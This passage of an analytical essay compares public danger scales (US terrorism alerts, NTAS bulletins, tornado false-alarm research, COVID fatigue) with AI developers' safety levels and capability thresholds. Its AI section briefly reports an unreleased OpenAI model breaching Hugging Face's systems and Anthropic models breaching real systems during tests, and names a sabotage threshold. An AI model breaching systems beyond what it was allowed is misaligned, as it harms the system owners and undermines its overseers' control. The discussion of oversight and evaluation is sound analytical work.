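|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| 1 | 8% | Yellow | Orange | Orange, renewed |
| 4 | 1% | Yellow | Orange | Orange, renewed |
| 5 | 0.5% | Yellow | Orange | Yellow |
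| 8 | 0.06% | Yellow | Orange | Yellow |
| 9 | 0.03% | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The sunset shortens the alert from nine months to five, which is still longer than the public needs. If the threat never quite disappeared and the chance stopped falling at 0.2%, the alert would stay up for ever without a sunset but would still lapse after five months with one.

The sunset works only if people blame officials less for letting an alert lapse than for deciding to lower it. If the blame for a lapse were also valued at $10 million, an official facing a constant 0.2% chance of an attack would renew the alert every month indefinitely.

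The national alerts came down faster than the model without a sunset predicts, and DHS's chronology suggests why. Officials justified four of the five reductions partly by the passing of a date, such as the 9/11 anniversary or the end of the holidays. These dates worked like informal sunsets because they gave officials a publicly checkable reason to lower the level. The financial and transit alerts had no such date. They lasted longer, and officials lowered them only after putting in place permanent security measures, which remained after the colour changed. The aviation alert had no such date either, and DHS never declared the new measures sufficient.

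### The dispute over political timing

The model leaves out any benefit politicians might gain from raising the level. By 2009 the colours had become a source of jokes and political controversy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. That year Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, published a memoir, *The Test of Our Times*. He wrote that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had urged him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, after Osama bin Laden released a new video. Ridge opposed this and wondered whether the motive was security or politics.

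Frances Townsend, President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser at the time, denied that politics had played any part in the discussion. Ridge then softened his claim, telling interviewers that nobody had pressured him.

Officials may have had a political motive for issuing warnings. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a terrorism warning. But the study covered many kinds of federal warning, few of which changed the colour, and people may have rallied round the president because of the events that prompted a warning. Even if the warnings themselves raised his approval rating, that would not show that anyone issued them for that purpose.

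The dates are also ambiguous. DHS raised the level for financial firms three days after the 2004 Democratic convention and lowered it eight days after the election. But the national level stayed at yellow throughout the campaign, including the weekend Ridge described. An administration that relied on the scale to win votes would probably have raised the level then. The controversy was still damaging, because DHS had published no criteria it could have used to show that a change was justified.

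Politics can also affect decisions to lower an alert level. Brigitte Nacos, Yaeli Bloch-Elkon and Robert Shapiro found that television news covered increases in the level far more prominently than reductions. An official who lowered the level would therefore have received little public credit for it.

### The 2009 task force

In 2009, DHS Secretary Janet Napolitano ordered a 60-day review of the scale. Townsend and William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, led a task force that also included mayors, governors, police chiefs and security specialists. According to the Associated Press (2009), the task force's balance of Democrats and Republicans was partly meant to provide political cover for any changes.

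The task force thought the scale worked reasonably well for institutions, because police forces, companies and state governments had written detailed plans for each level, but that it worked badly for the public. The summary in Security Debrief describes public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) had reported an erosion of confidence four years earlier and attributed it to poorly coordinated warnings and inconsistent messages.

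Half of the task force's members wanted to keep the colours because they found them clear and powerful, while the other half thought the colours had lost too much credibility. All agreed that a scale with colours would need substantial reform. The task force recommended three levels instead of five, with "Guarded" as the new baseline, acknowledging that the country would never return to green.

The task force's most useful finding was that alert levels need to be lowered as well as raised ("the escalators need to run both ways"). It proposed that any raised level return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Under that rule, DHS would have had to renew the aviation alert more than 100 times before April 2011, with evidence each time. The task force also wanted officials to tell the public afterwards what had happened to the threat.

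The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the meeting that approved the report. Council member Harold Schaitberger said he thought New York and Washington had been in "a permanent orange" since 2001, and asked how quickly the level would return to guarded. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow and that the burden would fall on those who wanted to keep a level up. Schaitberger was advising DHS on the scale but was unsure of the current colour, which supports the finding about indifference.

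### Alerts with an end date

The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which replaced the colour-coded levels, had no alert in force when DHS had nothing to report, so it had no equivalent of yellow that could remain in place indefinitely.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes the two types of alert the system had at launch. An Elevated alert warns of a credible threat without a specific time or place, and an Imminent alert warns of one that is specific and about to happen. Each was supposed to include a description of the threat, what the government was doing about it and recommended steps for people to take. Alerts could go to the public or only to the police and companies affected, according to Salisbury University.

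The Secretary could extend an alert past its end date if the threat changed, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. DHS therefore accepted the principle behind the 15-day rule but did not set a fixed period. A flexible period made sense for threats tied to a particular event, but it also let officials choose a distant end date.

DHS appears never to have issued either type of alert. Grossman called the system "silent since its inception" in May 2015, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. There may have been no threat that met the threshold, or the police may have stopped most plots before a public warning would have helped. The threshold may also have been too high, since an attack by one person with no known links to a group may never produce the credible intelligence that an alert requires.

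In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, DHS added a third type of notice, the bulletin. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) explains that bulletins covered general trends and developments that did not meet the thresholds for an alert. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary, said the terrorist threat had entered a "new phase".

### Renewal, then silence

The bulletins soon became almost continuous. The first lasted six months, and DHS issued another as it expired. The clearest example began in August 2021, when DHS issued the first of six consecutive bulletins. Each new bulletin took effect by the day the previous one expired. DHS issued the last in May 2023, so a terrorism bulletin was in force for 27 months without a break.

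Alerts were again staying in place, this time as bulletins that officials kept renewing. The model may explain why expiry dates did not prevent this. Bulletins required no extra police patrols, so nobody complained about the cost, and officials could renew one by rewriting a page or two of text. Letting a bulletin lapse before an attack would still have looked careless.

The renewals were partly defensible, since the threat may have persisted and every new bulletin had updated text, whereas the aviation alert had stayed at orange for years on the reasons given in 2006. But a notice that the threat is "heightened" can't mean much after two years, because by then people have no lower level to compare it with. Experiments on alert fatigue could test whether so many notices also made people less responsive.

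The run ended on 24 November 2023. DHS issued no further bulletin for almost 19 months, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). The next came on 22 June 2025, the day after US forces bombed nuclear sites in Iran. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of a heightened threat and low-level cyberattacks, and gave an end date of 22 September. DHS's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) added that there were no specific credible threats. The bulletin expired on schedule, and DHS did not renew it.

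The system then failed in the opposite way, by not alerting the public. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. The same day, DHS sent police forces a bulletin warning of possible attacks by individuals and of cyberattacks. Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026) reported two days later that the public had received nothing through NTAS. In March 2003, by contrast, the government raised the national alert level to orange because it expected a war in Iraq.

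A lapse in federal funding explains part of the silence. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) reported a notice on the NTAS website saying that the site had not been updated since 17 February, and argued that the lapse was no excuse during a war. The White House also held back a separate bulletin for police. According to Dawn's *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (2026), an official told Reuters that the bulletin was badly written and needed to be reviewed for accuracy.

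Salon (2026) found no current DHS notice on 16 March and dated the latest one to the previous June. International Business Times UK's *White House Accused of Blocking FBI Terror Warnings* is therefore probably mistaken in reporting that DHS issued a public bulletin on 5 March. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the silence "baffling", according to Newswav's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office*.

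The same pattern appeared before the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a federal warning that foreign terrorist groups were still encouraging attacks, but its reporters had obtained the document themselves and did not describe it as an NTAS notice. Formosa Deportiva's copy of the story quotes a DHS spokesperson as saying that day that the country faced a "heightened and increasingly complex" threat. The 2009 task force had advised against broad verbal warnings of this kind. Such warnings have no defined level or end date, so officials never have to decide whether to lower or renew them.

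## What repeated alerts do to public response

The task force that reviewed the US colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2009 described the public as indifferent to them at best. People often blame such indifference on alert fatigue, a weaker response caused by repeated or prolonged alerts. The term covers three different processes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Distrust, habituation and weariness

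The invented riverside town could suffer from all three. A family that has spent three nights at the school while its house stayed dry may stay at home on the fourth because the false alarms have made it distrust the alert. If the amber sign at the bridge stays on for six weeks, drivers may become habituated to the constant signal and stop noticing it, even if the river is dangerously high throughout. A resident who has had to park a mile away for those six weeks may see the sign and believe it, but still go back to parking by the water because they are weary of complying.

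| Process | Response should fall with | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The share of alerts that prove false | Fewer false alarms, or a better account of the odds |
| Habituation | The time a signal stays the same | Lowering or changing the signal |
| Weariness | The cost and length of the measures | Cheaper measures, money or practical help |

### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

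Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the share at 74% over five years. Even skilled forecasters will have a high share of false alarms if the danger is rare.

Suppose that 2% of days are dangerous, and that a warning system catches 90% of them but also sounds on 10% of safe days. Over 10,000 days, it gives 180 correct alerts on the 200 dangerous days and 980 false alarms on the 9,800 safe ones. Danger therefore follows only 180 of 1,160 alerts, or 15.5%. In general:

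share of alerts that prove right = (b × h) ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of days that are dangerous, h is the hit rate, and f is the false-positive rate (the share of safe days with an alert). If 20% of days were dangerous, the same system would be right 69% of the time.

The false-positive rate, the share of safe days with an alert, is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, the share of alerts that prove false. In the example, the false-positive rate is 10% and the false alarm ratio is 84.5%. The public experiences the false alarm ratio, because people rarely remember safe days without an alert.

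An agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but it will then miss more dangerous days. The next table shows this trade-off for the same system, assuming that its readings follow bell curves of equal width on safe and dangerous days.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 days | Dangerous days missed, out of 200 | Share of alerts that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
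| 10% | 980 | 20 | 15.5% |
| 5% | 490 | 36 | 25% |
| 2% | 196 | 61 | 41% |
| 1% | 98 | 81 | 55% |

The first increase in the cut point avoids about 31 false alarms for each extra dangerous day missed, but the last avoids only about five. Whether any of these increases is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does, including its effect on how people respond to the next alert.

US tornado forecasters have made a similar trade-off. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report that since 2012 the false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes detected and the advance notice given. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters' skill had not changed, but they had raised the threshold for issuing a warning.

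### False alarms and tornado deaths

The case for that decision rests partly on research by the economists Simmons and Sutter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) used differences in the false alarm ratio across the United States to explain tornado casualties from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio, even after adjusting for tornado strength, frequency and how much notice people had. Trainor and colleagues cite a 29–40% increase in the likelihood of casualties where the ratio is high, and attribute the figure to an earlier paper by Simmons and Sutter.

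That would be a large effect, but casualty records do not show whether people ignored the warning. An area where hills and trees hide tornadoes from view might have both more false alarms and more deaths, even if its residents trusted the forecasters.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. In counties with a higher false alarm ratio over the previous three years, fewer people had taken protective action. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. If 60 in 100 people would normally act, 18% lower odds would reduce that to about 55.

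People did not seem to know how often their local warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. The official ratio predicted whether people had acted, but their own ratings did not.

People disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of those interviewed described it as a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning that was never justified. A resident might also count a correct warning as false if the tornado struck the other side of the county.

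### The surveys that found no effect

Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people online in 12 south-eastern states in 2016. Their participants also underestimated the false alarm ratio, putting it at 39% on average when the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true ratio had no significant effect on whether they had acted after a tornado alert. The next table converts the published estimates from both studies to the same scale.

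| Survey | Change in the odds of acting when the true false alarm ratio is 10 points higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

If the intervals are accurate, they barely touch, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval for Trainor and colleagues is probably too narrow. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 different values of the ratio. Their model also left out tornado strength. If the counties with fewer false alarms happened to have the more frightening storms, people there would have sheltered more often for that reason.

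Few of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived where false alarms were uncommon, and about 30% lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. The surveys can therefore show that people respond similarly to high and even higher false alarm rates, but not how they would respond if warnings were usually right. The surveys also relied on participants' memories of a past tornado and counted anything from collecting supplies to sheltering as "action".

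Lim and colleagues found that people who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds for each 10-point increase in the perceived false alarm rate. Acting may instead have affected the perception, since someone who has sheltered unnecessarily is more likely to remember the false alarm. The answers may also be unreliable. People who thought false alarms were common should have rated alerts as less accurate, but the two ratings were almost unrelated.

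Other research is also divided. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both kinds of error lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated intention to respond to future warnings. Lim and colleagues cite a study of Nebraska students that, contrary to their own result, linked a higher perceived false alarm ratio to less sheltering. Older hurricane studies mostly found that an unnecessary evacuation did not stop people from leaving the next time.

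People get few chances to learn their county's record, which is one reason to doubt a strong effect. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys each had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. About nine would be false at a false alarm ratio of 70%, and about eleven at 85%. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, which fits the finding in both studies that perceived and true ratios were largely unrelated. The small difference also makes it harder to explain Trainor and colleagues' result as learned distrust.

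People may also forgive a false alarm. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, participants reported much more relief and gratitude than anger when a tornado did not appear. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow future warnings, 38% expected to second-guess them, and some expected both. These expectations are weak evidence of how people will behave.

Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt. Their evidence supports this advice only where nearly all warnings are already false. False alarms also take up people's time, even if nobody loses trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

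### An experiment with icy roads

Counties differ in more than their false alarms, a problem that experiments avoid. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had 388 people recruited from psychology courses manage a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. A computer told most participants to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a cut point, which varied by group. Half of the groups with this advice also saw the probability.

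The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The missed nights and total costs in this table follow from the published figures.

| Cut point for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
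| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance was highest at cut points of 20% and 30% and lower at 10% and 40%. At 10%, the computer advised salting almost every night, and participants often ignored it. At 40%, it raised the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezes, so ignoring its advice was often sensible. An agency that raises its cut point to win back trust can therefore lose compliance by missing more events.

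The cut point explains only about 3% of the variation in trust and 11% in compliance, as calculated from the test statistics. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, concluded that a slightly lower false alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions, but that telling people the probability of freezing improved both.

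Including the probability of freezing in the computer's advice probably helps because it changes what counts as an error. Advice to salt looks wrong after a mild night if it is given alone, but if it comes with a 25% chance of freezing, people should expect a mild night three times out of four. The advice is still good because a 25% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 cost of salt.

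The experiment shows that false alarms can cause distrust, but not how much distrust they cause outside the laboratory. Participants saw the results of 60 decisions in one session, whereas at the rate of tornado warnings in the south-east, 60 decisions would take more than 20 years. They also risked small cash prizes rather than their lives.

### The argument over behavioural fatigue

COVID-19 raised the question of whether people tire of rules that last for months, even when they can see that the danger is real. On 9 March 2020, two weeks before the first UK lockdown, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said he feared that fatigue might reduce compliance, according to Making Science Public's *Lockdown fatigue* (2021). Within a week, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence that "behavioural fatigue" existed. Harvey (2020) writes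 in *Behavioral Fatigue* that the government provided none, and that the origin of the idea remained unknown.

The idea had some basis. Maddock (2020) pointed out in *Sick of COVID-19?* that at least half of people who take up healthier habits, such as exercising more or giving up tobacco, relapse within six months. But the comparison with a lockdown is loose, because people can stop exercising whenever they like but can't visit a pub that is closed.

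Michie, West and Harvey (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, objected that the word “fatigue” implies people naturally tire of rules. In late October 2020 they saw no downward trend in UK compliance that would fit that description. They proposed looking instead at whether people had the capability, opportunity and motivation to comply. A warehouse worker may understand an instruction to stay at home for ten days and want to follow it, but be unable to afford the lost wages. Reminders or a break from the rules would not solve that problem, but sick pay might. Andy Burnham made a similar argument when he held out for more money before Greater Manchester entered Tier 3.

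Cross-country surveys suggest that both sides were partly right. Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, compared survey answers from 14 countries between March and December 2020. Mask-wearing rose, while physical distancing declined slightly and later recovered a little. This fits the prediction that weariness affects demanding measures more than easy ones, but the partial recovery does not fit a steady loss of stamina. People may instead have adjusted their behaviour to the rules and the number of infections. The surveys also relied on people's own reports of their behaviour.

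Belief in fatigue can do harm even where fatigue is slight. In *Pandemic fatigue?*, Reicher and Drury argue that adherence is mainly a practical matter. They note that people cited fatigue as a reason to delay restrictions in March 2020 and again that October, when scientific advisers had already called for a circuit breaker. Suppose infections double every week without restrictions and halve every two weeks with them. Waiting a week to limit fatigue would double infections, and the two extra weeks of restrictions needed to bring them back down would cause more fatigue than the delay avoided.

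The same risk exists for other hazards. In "Deaf Ears", Mackie (2016) describes how officials may play down a flood or bushfire, or delay a warning, because they worry that the public will tire of warnings.

### Whether fatigue explains why scales fail

To show that a scale failed because of alert fatigue, researchers would need to measure how people responded to the same alert early and late in the scale's use. They would also need to rule out other reasons for a decline, such as a weaker threat or vaguer advice. The main complaints about the US colour-coded terrorism alerts were not based on such measurements.

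Habituation could explain why people ignored yellow, which was almost always in force. But the public may have been indifferent from the start, before anyone had time to tire of the alert. Weariness also can't explain much of that indifference, because the colours required almost no action from households.

Some state and local spending fell from one orange alert to a later one. This is the closest thing to a repeated measurement, but the drop does not necessarily mean that people were tired of the alerts.

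Distrust is a more plausible explanation in Australia, where many people mistook the fire danger rating for the likelihood of a fire. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of days that seemed to them like false alarms, but explaining the rating would address the misunderstanding itself. People knew best what to do at the top level, perhaps because it was rare, but it also came with the clearest advice.

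The UK's COVID-19 alert level failed for a different reason. It imposed no rules that people could tire of, and ministers made their decisions without it.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect alert fatigue in some of these cases, but fatigue is a weak explanation for the failure of a whole scale. Vague advice, misunderstood alert levels and missing rules are easier to document, and any of them could stop people from responding even to the first alert.

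Researchers could better test the effect of repeated alerts by asking people whether they have switched off emergency alerts on their mobile phones. They could survey the same people before and after a run of alerts, in places with many false alarms and places with few. Switching off alerts is more serious than ignoring a single message because the person also loses the accurate ones.

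## AI safety levels compared with the older scales

AI companies also use danger levels, but mainly to guide their own actions. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind each list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model needs. The public rarely has to act when a model reaches a new level, so alert fatigue is a minor concern. It matters more whether a company can tell when a model has reached a level and whether it then does what it promised.

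### The developers' levels

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the microbes it handles, from level 1 for harmless bacteria to level 4 for viruses such as Ebola. The comparisons with fire ratings, pandemic phases and colour-coded terrorism alerts are not Anthropic's, and they can reveal similar faults but not a common origin.

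An ASL originally described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to the safeguards, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force as version 3.4 since 8 July, keeps ASLs only as names for protections that already exist. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". It now sets out four capability thresholds and the kind of safety argument a developer should make at each:

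- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons (CB-1).
- The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind (CB-2).
- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- The model can automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields, above all AI itself.

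OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI said it wanted each level to correspond to specific commitments. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Low and Medium had no comparable safeguards, a fault that reviewers had also found in WHO's pandemic phases. Dropping the two levels fixed that fault but also removed a public sign that a model was getting closer to High.

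Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026 it added a tier called Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels, which mark the abilities that call for its strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). A lower tier is worth having if it gives staff something to do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this one triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical.

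### Capability, misuse and remaining risk

A capability threshold resembles an Australian fire danger rating in that it describes what could happen if somebody tried to misuse the model, not how likely anyone is to try. It also doesn't show how much danger is left after safeguards. Suppose 200 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon. At the same capability level, two people would get help if the safeguards blocked 99% of them, and 100 would if the safeguards blocked 50%.

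Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded models before and after safeguards, and its limit on releases applied to the second grade. Fortune (2025) describes that limit as a promise not to release anything above medium risk. The 2025 levels measure capability, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic also assesses the remaining risk separately, in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months.

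The two judgements can differ. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report with access to confidential data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Both conclusions make sense if the threshold is an early warning, but a reader who saw only "threshold crossed" would probably assume that the risk was high.

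All three developers now assess each danger separately. OpenAI used to take the highest grade in any category as the overall grade. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium overall because of a borderline medium grade for persuasion, although the other three categories were low. The next year it removed persuasion from the framework and addressed it in its product usage rules instead. Separate levels avoid merging different dangers into one number, but developers still assign them only to the dangers on their lists.

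Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks as one of its main categories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd, but he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. His objection has become stronger since July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Hurricane categories also omit the water that causes most deaths, but the National Hurricane Center issues separate warnings for it. Anthropic can also cover cyber risk in other documents, though someone who reads only its four thresholds would not see it.

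### When the tests no longer settle the question

The thresholds for AI safety levels are written in words, and developers use tests to judge whether a model has reached them. Anthropic's first policy called for testing models early enough that they would still need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such a precise safety margin.

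Tests can also become too easy. Once models pass nearly all of them, the results no longer show how far the models' abilities exceed what the tests measure, just as a river gauge that ends at 5 m gives the same reading for a 5 m flood and a 7 m flood. This happened to Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

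Sixteen researchers who use a model every day know things that a test cannot measure. But they work for the same company, on similar tasks, so they may all make the same mistake, and a second survey there would not reveal it.

Developers have dealt with this uncertainty by raising levels as a precaution:

| Date | Decision | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model needed them |
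| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity | It classified the model as a precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra | It could not rule out Critical for cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity | It made a formal determination |

It can be sensible to use safeguards on a model that is probably harmless. For COVID-19, Bilinski and colleagues used a rule that weighs the benefit of acting against the harm of a false alarm. By that rule, if safeguards do 19 times as much good on a dangerous model as they do harm on a harmless one, a developer should use them whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%.

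A precautionary level does not show whether the model is dangerous or the tests are poor. If tests keep lagging behind models' capabilities, a developer may be unable to rule out danger in any new model. Every new model would then get the same level, as almost every US county did on CDC's transmission scale in early 2022.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to apply. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

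The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate means achieving two years' gain in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be only 1.3 times the normal rate, because the gains multiply.

The new rate must also be double both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

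In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress at its normal rate, even if progress would otherwise have slowed to half that rate as researchers ran out of easy improvements. AI would then be doubling the pace compared with a world without it, but Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

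That autumn, several judgements of the threshold appeared within a few days:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR | Models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
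| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the last two judgements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected pace. METR calculated from the figures in the confidential version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline above, that is a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace had exactly doubled. Existing measurements are probably not precise enough to distinguish the two. METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

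The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had started the faster progress of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it. A threshold that depends on cause is harder to check than one that depends only on speed, because nobody can rerun the year without the AI tools.

Anthropic's use of expectations can give earlier warning than test scores, because by the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards, and that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. But outsiders need to see a forecast to judge it. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic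 had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help rivals go faster. Hurricane forecasts don't have this problem, since publishing a wind speed does not make the storm stronger. His argument does not explain why Anthropic could not keep its methods secret and still publish a range for the acceleration it expects.

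### Who decides, and when the wording changes

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes possible review by an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. At both companies, the people who declare a level work for the organisation that must bear the costs of that level.

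AI developers face the opposite incentive from the officials who kept US aviation at orange. Those officials risked blame for lowering the alert but did not bear the expense of keeping it up. A developer that raises a level has to pay for safeguards and may lose ground to competitors, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a missed danger. This suggests that AI levels will go up too late rather than stay up too long.

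Anthropic and OpenAI raised levels as a precaution, before they had proof, which is evidence against the simplest version of that prediction. But Anthropic had spent months preparing its ASL-3 safeguards, so activating them was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work would have been. A better test is whether a company stops work when a level requires it to.

Companies can also revise a level's definition, and Anthropic has done so several times shortly before applying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records that the company removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. On 26 May 2026 it reworded the CB-2 threshold. Two weeks later it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, although the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced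 attackers. The July change to the automated research threshold came a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the main biological danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, not from an employee stealing one. Anthropic also published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026 and released models often, so some revisions were bound to fall just before a decision. This makes their timing weaker evidence of a motive. Even so, outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a convenient change. They had the same difficulty in August 2022, when the UK redefined its COVID-19 alert levels and then lowered the level in the same month.

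An agency can reduce this doubt by applying the old and new definitions to the same case and publishing both results. The CDC did this for five earlier dates when it changed its COVID-19 scale. If Anthropic did the same for each model it assesses after changing its definitions, readers could see whether the new wording changed the outcome.

### What a level obliges the developer to do

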